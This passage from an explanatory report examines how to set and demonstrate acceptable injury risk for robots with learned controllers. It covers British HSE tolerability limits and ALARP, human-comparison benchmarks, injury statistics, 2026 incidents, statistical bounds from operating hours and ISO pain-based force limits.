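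HSE admits that "these limits rarely bite", and explains that they came from the activities that are hardest to control. It first suggested the figure of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear power stations. According to the nuclear guidance on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, other industries need not use precisely the same limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. HSE also calls its figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, but industry uses them widely. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises the results.

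The ceiling has two other gaps that matter for robots. It counts only deaths, so a robot that crushed somebody's hand every month could still meet it. It also leaves out what the public will tolerate. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license providers of adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low. HSE says this was because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take charge of young people. A company that puts humanoids in nurseries should expect the same reaction to its first serious accident, whatever the average risk.

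### From one worker to ten thousand robots

Engineers usually express machine reliability per hour, so an assessor has to convert the yearly limits. A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year. If the worker spends all of them near the robot, a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year comes to 0.001 ÷ 2,000, or 5 in 10 million per hour. If a manufacturer sells 10,000 such robots, each with one worker beside it, and every robot just meets the limit, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 × 0.001, or ten per year.

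| Yearly limit for each worker | The same limit per hour | Expected deaths per year among 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 10 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 100 million | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 5 in 10 billion | 0.01, or one per century |

The limit caps each worker's risk, but the expected number of deaths also depends on how many workers there are. Even at an annual risk of 1 in a million, a fleet of a million robots, each working beside one person, would kill about one person a year. On the ex post view, the manufacturer should plan for that death, even though no worker is in more danger than if the fleet were small.

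A per-person limit allows more deaths in total when more people share the exposure. Suppose the robot stands in a shop, where 40 regular customers each spend 50 hours a year near it, one at a time, for the same total of 2,000 hours. The limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 per person per year, so the robot may cause 40 × 0.0001, or 0.004 deaths per year. That is four times what the limit for workers allows for a single worker, although that limit is laxer per person. A fleet of 10,000 robots in such shops could kill 40 people a year without putting anyone above the limit. An assessor of a public robot should therefore set a limit per robot-hour as well as per person.

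HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. This limit came from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, and HSE applies it to single events at major industrial sites. A faulty software update that killed one person in each of 50 warehouses would not count as a single event, even though the deaths had the same cause. No HSE limit covers errors shared across a robot fleet, so whoever approves the fleet has to set one.

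### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers who meet the ceiling to reduce risk further "so far as is reasonably practicable". Specialists usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE treats the two phrases as the same test. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof of an underground road. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a precaution out only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

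The gross disproportion test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a scanner lasts ten years and would cut a worker's yearly chance of death beside a robot from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. It would prevent 0.00009 × 10, or 0.0009 deaths. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the benefit is worth £900. If the scanner cost £1,500, an employer who only compared cost with benefit would refuse to buy it. Under the test, the employer would probably have to buy it, because the cost is less than twice the benefit. A £200,000 redesign of the production line would cost more than 200 times the same benefit, and the employer could reasonably refuse. Between those figures the answer is unclear because, as HSE acknowledges, the courts have said little about what the duty requires.

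The legal basis for favouring safety so strongly is also open to argument. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the British trade magazine SHP, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act under which HSE now prosecutes employers.

Employers seldom need the calculation, because HSE expects them to follow established good practice as a minimum, whatever the estimated risk. If good practice calls for a guard, the employer must fit one, however briefly the machine runs. But hardly any good practice exists yet for humanoids. According to its *Expert guidance on risk management*, HSE has separate guidance for such unusual work, where the employer has to make the argument from the beginning.

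The first precaution to consider is keeping the person away from the robot. If a turntable costs £3,000 and adds two seconds to each handover, an employer who doesn't install one has to show that this expense is grossly disproportionate to the danger of handing over brackets directly. That will often be hard to show for a strong robot arm.

Both the duty and the ceiling depend on an estimate of the risk, though. An employer who underestimates how often a learned controller makes dangerous movements will also underestimate the value of every safeguard.

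### No worse than a person doing the job

Another option is to require that the robot be no more dangerous than a human doing the same work. People already tolerate human mistakes, so nobody has to decide from scratch how many deaths are acceptable. Regulators of self-driving cars have developed this idea furthest.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held that the state may license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, the remaining risks that are technically unavoidable do not count against automated driving. The commission added that cars that keep learning while in use may be allowable only to the extent that they make driving safer, and must still meet the safety requirements for vehicle control.

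A positive balance can still leave some people worse off. Suppose forklift drivers in a warehouse injure ten people a year, all of them other drivers, and robots would injure six, all of them packers who never went near a forklift. Replacing the drivers with robots would reduce injuries overall but put the packers at greater risk. The commission considered a similar problem with cars. It thought that programming a car to minimise casualties in unavoidable accidents could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk equally, and it compared such a rule to compulsory vaccination. But it also insisted that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The same reasoning would require a positive balance for the warehouse's packers as well as for its whole staff.

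Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and their use to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. It is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that their opinions differed.

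In its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposes that automated vehicles drive at least as safely as a careful and competent driver. It rejects a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because early deployments are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, and collision figures are available only after the government has approved the vehicle. Officials would instead check how the vehicle drives, including whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. Under the draft, developers should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

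An assessor could test a robot arm in the same way, by checking that it slows down when a hand comes near and keeps sharp edges turned away from people. Such tests are practical, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

The comparison is also harder to make for robots than for cars. The consultation cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Waymo could calculate this because there are crash statistics for human drivers. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often people hurt each other while handing over brackets. That rate must be tiny, and a strong robot would probably not match it. But the same robot might pass easily if the assessor compares it with the whole job as people do it now, including the back injuries from lifting. The choice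 of comparison can decide the result, so the assessor should make it before seeing the robot's record.

The unit used to measure risk matters too. A robot may injure people half as often per hour as the worker it replaces. But if it runs for three shifts a day in a factory that used to run one, and people are near it throughout, injuries per day rise by half.

### How much safer people want machines to be

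Surveys suggest that most people want a machine to be safer than a human, not just as safe. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three American studies with 4,566 participants in all. In the first, 1,745 people gave the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride, half of them in a self-driving car and half with a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. Part of the reason was that people overrated their own driving. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

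Overconfidence only partly explained how safe people wanted self-driving cars to be. In the third study, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people wrongly believe they are better than average. Those participants then rated their own driving lower and required less safety from human drivers, but the study did not detect a lower requirement for self-driving cars.

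In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept given levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven vehicles and others judged self-driving ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents hoped for about a hundredth of the present traffic risk.

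A British survey of 1,000 people in December 2024 used the legal benchmark of a careful and competent driver. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that 36.8% would use a self-driving vehicle as safe as such a driver, and 56.5% would use one that was slightly safer. The share reached three in four only for a vehicle that was much safer.

These numbers are weak evidence about what workers would accept from a robot. The questions were hypothetical, and most of them concerned passengers, who can choose another ride. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) also criticises this field for asking people mainly how risky they find the machines, and much less about human drivers.

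People who bear a risk may also judge it differently from those who create it. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people, in which drivers and non-drivers met separately. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in the Leicester workshop agreed. Participants accepted "careful and competent" as the benchmark for self-driving vehicles only once they understood that it meant better than the average driver, and they distrusted safety information that came directly from manufacturers. Someone setting a risk limit for robots in a warehouse should therefore ask the packers as well as the managers.

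Strict safety requirements can lead to more deaths if they delay a safer machine. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation RAND that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This argument is weaker for robots because, unlike cars, they can often do the dangerous work behind a barrier while engineers improve them.

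Uncertainty about a robot's injury rate is also a reason for a safety margin, regardless of public opinion. If the true rate could be four times an assessor's estimate, the estimate must be no more than a quarter of a person's rate to ensure that the robot is no more dangerous.

### Pain but not injury

All these limits require an estimate of how often harm will occur. Limiting the kind of harm avoids the need for one. A common rule for collaborative applications allows a robot to bump into a person hard enough to hurt but not to injure, and engineers convert this into a maximum force for each part of the body. The rule suits a learned controller because engineers can limit the force of its movements without predicting them.

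HSE recommends similar reasoning for hazards whose probability nobody knows. The assessor describes a credible scenario, which may be the worst one possible, and chooses precautions as if it will happen. For example, if a chemical might cause cancer, HSE would assume that it does and control it very stringently. With a robot, the assessor would assume that the arm will at some point make the worst movement its motors and safety limits allow, and ask what that would do to the nearest person.

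The rule does not limit how often a robot may hurt a worker, so an arm could bump someone painfully every ten minutes, or 48 times in an eight-hour shift. A force that only hurts an adult's forearm could injure an eye or a toddler, and a nudge that is harmless to someone on the ground can kill someone on a ladder. The rule also excludes robots that have to be strong to be useful.

A robot can harm a worker without touching them, as when a packer spends every shift afraid of an arm that always stops in time. The British guide BS 8611 covers such cases by treating ethical harms the way engineers treat physical ones. According to BSI, the British standards body that publishes it, ethical hazards include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. The 2016 edition, as described in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial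 and financial, and environmental. The guide defines an ethical risk as a possible ethical harm arising from exposure to a hazard, and for each risk it suggests precautions and ways to check that they work. The packer's fear therefore goes into the risk assessment along with the moving arm, and someone has to address it.

BS 8611 helps an assessor identify harms more than it helps them decide how much harm is acceptable. Fear, for example, has no unit in which to set a yearly limit. A manufacturer also cannot use the guide as proof of safety, because *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* notes that it is only guidance and nobody can claim to comply with it.

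Methods for finding ethical hazards are also at an early stage. *EHAZOP* (2024) adapts a group exercise for finding hazards. Its inventors tried it on Ari, a humanoid robot at the University of Hertfordshire, but they were the only five participants, and none of them would have had to live with the robot.

### What Performance Level d covers

A force limit protects people only while it works, so engineers also limit how often a safety function may fail. The international standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from Performance Level a, the least reliable, to e. Performance Level d, the grade that matters most for robots, requires a dangerous failure rate between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves people unprotected, such as a light curtain that no longer stops the arm. A curtain fault that stops the arm for no reason is a nuisance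 but not dangerous.

Designers choose the required Performance Level from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a large orchard robot that needed level d during the research project but would have needed level e, which is ten times stricter, in commercial use. Its designers could not make it small and weak enough to be harmless, so they planned several layers of protection. They also recommended keeping people away from the commercial version so that it would no longer need level e.

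HSE's limit for workers can't be compared directly with a Performance Level, because it counts deaths rather than failures of one safety function. The limit comes to 5 in 10 million per hour, which is within the range for Performance Level d. At the worst rate that level d permits, 10,000 robots that each run for 2,000 hours a year would have 20 such failures a year. A failure can injure someone only if the robot does something dangerous before the staff notice the fault.

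The level also covers only how reliably the stop works once triggered. It does not cover how often the learned controller will make a stop necessary or whether the sensors will detect the danger. Suppose that once every 1,000 hours the controller makes a movement that would injure the worker unless the robot stopped, and staff test the stop at the start of each eight-hour shift. If the stop fails during a shift, the fault goes unnoticed for about four hours on average. At one failure per million hours, the chance that the stop is broken at any given moment is about 4 in a million. The worker faces two dangerous movements a year, so the yearly chance of an injury from a broken stop is about 8 in a million, or 1 in 125,000.

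Now suppose that the stop cannot detect one in every 100 of those dangerous movements. For instance, the arm might turn the sharp edge of a bracket towards the worker's palm without going too fast or breaking a beam. Even with the stop working perfectly, the worker's yearly chance of injury is 2 × 0.01, or 1 in 50. Upgrading the stop to Performance Level e would cut the first risk to a tenth or less but would not change the second. To reduce the second, the engineer would have to blunt the bracket, add a sensor that detects the edge, or train a controller that makes the mistake less often.

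## Estimating the risk from accidents and operating hours

To hold a robot to a yearly limit, an assessor has to estimate how often it will hurt someone. Accident records for conventional industrial robots go back decades, but those robots mostly work with nobody near them. Robots with learned controllers have spent so little time within reach of people that even a record with no injuries would be weak evidence of safety.

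### Deaths and injuries from conventional robots

The most careful count of robot-related deaths at work in the US comes from NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace safety. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to check that a robot had played a part. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 34 of them the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 it hit the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

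The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, describes a death in 2018 that followed this pattern. A 63-year-old employee went into a workcell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to test the repair. The employee watched the three robots complete two cycles and stepped into one robot's area during the third. The arm came down on the employee's head. The robot was apparently only repeating its cycle, so anyone who had watched it could have predicted the movement.

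Most robot deaths probably happen to people who have gone inside the fence around a conventional robot. Layne judged that most of the 41 cases involved traditional industrial robots, which usually work in cells, and over half the deaths happened during maintenance. But the records don't prove this, because only 10 of the 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain, and many of the others are too brief to rule one out.

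Less serious injuries fit the pattern less well. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 claims injured workers filed with the state's insurer. The robot was caged in 150 cases and uncaged in 336, and the other 590 claims were too vague to tell. About 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work, and many did not involve a robot hitting anyone. A fifth of the claims were for strains, for example from loading parts, a tenth were for slips and falls, and in 202 cases the robot had no power. Suresh and colleagues classed three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, but they applied that label to tasks such as welding and material handling, so it is not evidence about robots with learned controllers.

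The kind of severe injury depends on the type of robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly broke legs and feet. The study recommends sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, which matters for any robot that passes parts to people.

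These counts depend heavily on what people call a robot. EHS Today reports that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a longer period. Differing definitions may explain the gap. American injury databases have no standard code for robots, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*. Layne expects the keyword search missed some deaths.

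### Whether robots make a workplace safer

Accident counts leave out the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the net effect. They had injury rates for tens of thousands of American workplaces a year from 2005 to 2011, but no record of which ones used robots. So they estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 1990 and the number of robots each industry later used nationwide. To avoid crediting robots with the effects of other changes in American industry, they used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to predict their spread in the United States.

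Gihleb and colleagues found that an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers per year, compared with an average of 7.1. In manufacturing the reduction was 1.75. Injury rates between 1996 and 2001 did not fall faster in the areas that would later gain more robots, which makes it more likely that the robots caused the improvement. But the study found no significant effect on the most serious injuries, the ones that kept people away from work.

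Industrial robots of that period generally worked at a distance from people, and Gihleb and colleagues suggest that injuries fell because workers moved to less physical tasks. The result is therefore poor evidence about how safe it is to work next to a robot.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries. At those rates, if a traditional warehouse had 10 severe and 100 non-severe injuries a year, a robotic one would have 6 and 177. Non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, which suggests that the pace of work contributed. An assessor should therefore count injuries from keeping up with a robot as well as those from colliding with it.

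### What caused the injuries of 2026

When a robot with a learned controller hurts someone, the controller may have chosen a harmful movement, but it's also possible that the robot was following a script, a person gave it the wrong command, or the venue let people get too close. A video of the accident may not show which of these happened.

A video that spread in early June 2026 shows a Unitree G1 robot in a clown wig kicking a small boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick, and says such shows display moves that people have programmed into the robot. Russia's state broadcaster, in RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), reports that the parents say staff were operating it. Both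 accounts can be true, since an operator can trigger a scripted move. In either case, people chose the kick and let a child stand within its reach. The boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother said staff were slow to react, according to a Shanghai Daily report cited by Zwiezen (2026) in *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event*.

News coverage of the kick is not a reliable basis for a more precise estimate. The subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) cites engineers who say the robot was working "as intended", but the article quotes no engineer. Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons, while Prada puts the torque of the robot's joints at over 100 newton-metres, so one figure may be a garbled version of the other.

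The same month, a robot dog hit a two-year-old girl in the forehead when she crouched down to play with it outside a robot shop in Wuhan. According to *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*, a People's Daily article by 方 (2026), her family says that another child was operating the robot and that staff gave no warning. The shop said that it normally tells children to keep their distance, did not know exactly what had happened, and would fence off an area for trying out the robots. If the family is right, the cause was an untrained operator in a badly arranged space.

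In the Korean case, the robot's hot load caused the injury. On 14 November 2026, a boy in a restaurant in Pocheon looked back while walking and collided with an approaching serving robot, which spilled beef soup on his arm. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reports that he suffered second-degree burns. His guardian argues that the restaurant should have covered the soup and put hot dishes lower on the robot. Nobody has reported whether the robot detected the boy or tried to stop, but a lid might have prevented the burn even if the robot did neither.

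So none of the three cases is evidence that an unpredictable learned controller caused the harm. Older cases add little evidence. In 2016, a worker at a Shenzhen trade fair pressed "forward" instead of "back" and drove a robot into a glass panel, which broke and cut a visitor's ankle. The manufacturer said the robot's open visor had switched off its obstacle sensors. Lim mentions a G1 that injured a child with its arm during a dance routine in Shanxi in March 2026, and a robot that left its track at a sports event and ran into a spectator. The sports event case is the best candidate for a controller error, but Lim gives no cause.

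The claim is stronger if "cannot be controlled" also covers open-ended surroundings. All three injuries in 2026 happened where untrained children could walk up to a working robot. Replacing a learned controller with a script would not have removed that danger, and would have reduced it less than a rope to keep the audience back. In Xinjiang, the robot's script was probably part of the danger.

Three cases without a proven controller error also do not show that learned controllers are safe. 方 explains that one cannot tell from footage alone whether a robot failed to recognise a person, received a wrong command or was in an unsuitable place. The companies hold the operating logs, which contain the data that could settle this.

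### Why nobody can turn these cases into a rate

Calculating an injury rate requires the number of hours during which somebody could have been hurt, and nobody has published that number for humanoid shows. Lim's two G1 injuries in 2026 would mean one injury per 500,000 hours if 10,000 robots had each performed for 100 hours, but one per 10,000 hours if 1,000 robots had each performed for 20. Both guesses are plausible, and the second gives a rate 50 times as high as the first.

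Conventional robots have the same problem. Gihleb and colleagues give an average of 1.71 robots per 1,000 American workers in 2011, when about 153.5 million people worked at some point in the year. If that average held nationally, there were about 260,000 robots. Layne's 41 deaths come to 1.6 a year, or very roughly one death a year for every 165,000 robots. The rate is low partly because most of those robots had nobody near them most of the time. No statistics record how many hours people spent within reach of each robot. If it was only ten hours a year, the risk of death during those hours was about 6 in 10 million per hour, slightly above HSE's upper limit for workers. If it was 100 hours, the risk was a tenth of that.

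The number of injuries is uncertain too. Suresh and colleagues point out that many very large employers insure themselves, so they do not appear in the Ohio data, and that some workers don't file claims because they fear retaliation. Claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, but the researchers had no reliable counts of employees, so they could not calculate whether the risk to each worker fell.

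Near misses usually go unrecorded. Suppose a robot's arm swings past a packer's head and hits nobody. The controller has made the same error it would have made if the packer had been standing ten centimetres closer, but no claim or news story follows. If one dangerous swing in 100 hits someone, a company that records only injuries discards 99% of its evidence about the controller.

Viral videos also distort people's impression of the risk. Millions may watch a humanoid in a clown wig kick a child, which some find funny and others alarming, but far fewer will see a warehouse robot break a worker's toe. Zwiezen, who writes for the games website Kotaku, says that covering spectacular robot failures has become "a bit of a beat". The number of such stories depends on the number of cameras, robots and interested editors as well as on the danger. An assessor can use these stories to find hazards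 that nobody had thought of, such as soup at the height of a child's arm, but not to estimate how often people get hurt.

### What a clean record can prove

Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, reports that its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation and now work in nine customer facilities (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). The article gives no injury count. Suppose, in the company's favour, that nobody has been seriously injured.

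If serious injuries happen independently at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of n hours without a serious injury would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

For Agility, the bound is 3 ÷ 65,000, or about 4.6 serious injuries per 100,000 hours. At that rate, someone who worked beside a robot for 2,000 hours a year could expect a serious injury about every 11 years. Digit's true rate may be far lower, but 65,000 hours without a serious injury are too few to rule out a rate almost that high.

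HSE's upper limit for workers is equivalent to a risk of death of 5 in 10 million per hour. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's risk is below this limit, a company would need 3 ÷ 0.0000005, or 6 million, operating hours without a death. That is about 92 times Agility's total. Showing that a robot meets the stricter limits would take far more hours.

| Yearly limit on a worker's risk of death | Hours needed without a death | Time needed with 1,000 robots, each beside one worker for 2,000 hours a year |
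|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 million | 3 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 million | 30 years |
| 1 in a million | 6 billion | 3,000 years |

The test is also hard to pass. A robot with half the permitted death rate would have only a 22% chance of getting through 6 million hours without killing anyone, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would have a 74% chance. After one death, the company would need about 9.5 million hours in total to show the same thing. If the robot's rate were exactly at the limit, about three people would die during the 6 million hours. A company that relied on this test alone would be testing the robot's safety on its customers' workers.

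Assessors can learn more from events that happen more often. Suppose again a controller makes a dangerous movement about once every 1,000 hours. Then 65,000 hours would contain about 65 of them, enough to estimate their rate to within about 25%. Engineers can separately measure how often the safeguards fail to stop such a movement, using dummies instead of people, and multiply the two figures. This works only if the safeguards are no more likely to fail in the situations that cause the controller's dangerous movements. If glare blinds both the controller's camera and the sensor that should trigger the stop, the true risk is much higher than the product.

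The 3/n rule applies in full only when operating hours are the sole evidence that a robot is safe. There may be other evidence, for example that its arm is too weak to break a bone.

### Hours behind a barrier

Agility's existing hours are weaker evidence than the bound suggests. Digits before the new Digit 5 had to work behind physical barriers, so people were rarely close enough to hit. For a robot in a shared space, n should include only the hours when a person was within reach. If that was the case for 1% of Agility's 65,000 hours, n would be 650 and the upper bound would be about 4.6 in 1,000 per hour, 100 times higher. The barriers may have kept the actual share close to zero.

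The robot and its work are changing too. Claims Journal describes the previous model, the Digit 4, as known for stacking plastic bins. Agility intends the Digit 5 to load machines, sort parts and inspect items. It has redesigned legs and new sensors, and can carry about 50 pounds instead of 35. In a shared space, its cameras will record hands, faces and passing colleagues, which they seldom did when the robot worked behind plexiglass walls. Thousands of hours with the same bins may have tested few of the situations the robot will face in a shared space.

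Hours behind a barrier are still useful for measuring faults that do not depend on people. Agility could report how often its robots fell, dropped a bin or moved in a way that would have hit someone standing nearby. An assessor could use those figures to estimate part of the risk before anyone removed the barrier.

### Simulation and software updates

Simulation seems to be a way around the shortage of operating hours. A company that ran 10,000 simulated robots in parallel at normal speed would accumulate 6 million hours in 25 days without endangering anyone. It could also simulate situations that would be wrong to test with real people, such as a child running under a robot's raised arm, and repeat them thousands of times with small changes.

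But a simulation without accidents gives an upper bound on the risk only in the situations it covers. Suppose it covers 99% of what happens in a real warehouse, and the robot never hurts anyone in those situations. If the robot kills someone once every 10,000 hours in the remaining 1%, the overall rate is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million per hour. That is twice HSE's upper limit, and more simulated hours would never reveal it. The missing 1% is likely to include the odd things that people do, because programmers can simulate only behaviour they have thought of or recorded. An assessor can check a simulation by using it to predict something frequent, such as how many times a week the robot will stop for a passing worker, and comparing the prediction with real trials. A good match makes the simulation more credible but does not prove that it gets rare events right.

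Updates make past operating hours less relevant. When a company retrains a learned controller, the new version may avoid an old mistake and make a new one. Strictly, the count of hours without a death restarts at zero. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year and get a new controller every month would collect only about 167,000 hours per version, far fewer than the 6 million needed to bring the upper bound on the risk of death down to HSE's limit. Even if nobody died, the upper bound would be 1.8 in 100,000 per hour, 36 times that limit.

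Most updates leave much of the robot's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all the earlier hours would be too strict. Engineers can replay recorded situations to the new version and look for movements that have become more dangerous. They can also keep some parts out of the update. If the emergency stop runs on separate hardware that the new software cannot alter, the evidence that it works remains valid, and engineers only need to measure again how often the controller makes it necessary. Companies should therefore record hours and near misses separately for each version of the controller, so that a bad month after an update is not hidden by years of good results.

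## Limiting force, speed and distance

The main engineering reply to the moral case is that nobody needs to know what a robot will do if nothing it can do would seriously injure anyone. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) applies this idea by counting a robot as safe when it stays within limits that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. ISO usually sets these limits in terms of force, speed, energy or distance.

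Engineers can let a robot touch people but keep the contact too weak to injure them (power and force limiting), or they can slow or stop the robot as someone approaches (speed and separation monitoring). In both cases, a safety function that the learned controller cannot override must enforce the limit. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls for this function to meet Performance Level d. It also says testers should switch off any force or speed limit that is not a safety function, or assume the worst the machine could do. Testers therefore cannot rely on a controller having moved gently in every trial.

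### How researchers measured pain

In 2016, ISO published detailed limits on contact between robots and people in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The limits roughly mark the point where people begin to feel pain, which, unlike injury, researchers can test on volunteers.

Earlier work on robot collisions borrowed injury measures from car crash tests, sometimes incorrectly. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, point out that two early papers calculated the Head Injury Criterion with acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. Because the criterion raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, this mistake would make the score about 300 times too high.

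For the pain limits, the University of Mainz tested more than 100 people to find how much squeezing pressure they could take. Most of the other limits in the specification were provisional because nobody had a complete set of verified values, according to *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019). Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, tried to supply a complete set by testing over 100 people (Fraunhofer IFF, 2021).

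To imitate clamping, a supervisor strapped the volunteer's arm or leg in place and turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against it. At the first slight pain, the volunteer moved a switch and the rod sprang back. To imitate a bump, the supervisor repeatedly released a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg, raising its speed in small steps, up to 1.25 metres per second, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they could not brace themselves. Some tests used a blunt foam pad and others an aluminium block with rounded edges.

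People could tolerate more force when contact was brief or covered a larger area. On the back of the dominant hand, Behrens and Pliske recommend a limit of 150 newtons for clamping and 320 for a bump. (A newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams.) Because duration and area both matter, the specification treats clamping and bumping separately and limits pressure as well as force.

The specification is meant to set each limit at the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, which means that three-quarters of them had already felt pain at a lower load. Most people would therefore feel some pain at the limit, even though *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a guide from the robot-equipment company Robotiq, gives the rule as contact that "shall not result in pain or injury". They would probably not be seriously harmed, because Behrens and Pliske found that the forces that caused pain were well below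 those that cause severe injuries, and no volunteer's injury led to a payment from the study's insurer.

The values are also in dispute. For a clamped palm on the weaker hand, the Mainz data give a pressure limit of 260 newtons per square centimetre, while Fraunhofer's give 70. If the corner of a bracket pressed on that palm over 10 square millimetres, the Mainz limit would allow 26 newtons and Fraunhofer's only 7. Behrens and Pliske do not believe the Mainz values represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they cite a 2019 South Korean study with results similar to their own. But their comparison group had only 11 people. The two institutes agreed much better on force, so the difference may lie in how they measured or analysed pressure. Until someone explains the difference, an assessor should use the lower value.

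ISO noted in the specification that it expected the limits to change. In 2025, after nearly eight years of work, it published a revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which now incorporates the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. The new edition also adds robot classes with their own safety requirements and test methods, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The standard refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots" because safety depends on the task as well as the robot.

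### From a force to a speed

Motors and sensors can keep a robot from pushing too hard, but a moving arm also hits with its own momentum. Engineers therefore convert the permitted force into a maximum speed.

They treat the struck part of the body as a spring with stiffness k. Compressing a spring until it pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). In the worst case, all the energy that the collision can release goes into this spring. That energy is ½μv², where v is the speed at which robot and person meet and μ is their reduced mass, a way of combining the two masses:

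μ = (body mass × robot mass) ÷ (body mass + robot mass)

Setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit:

v = F/√(μk)

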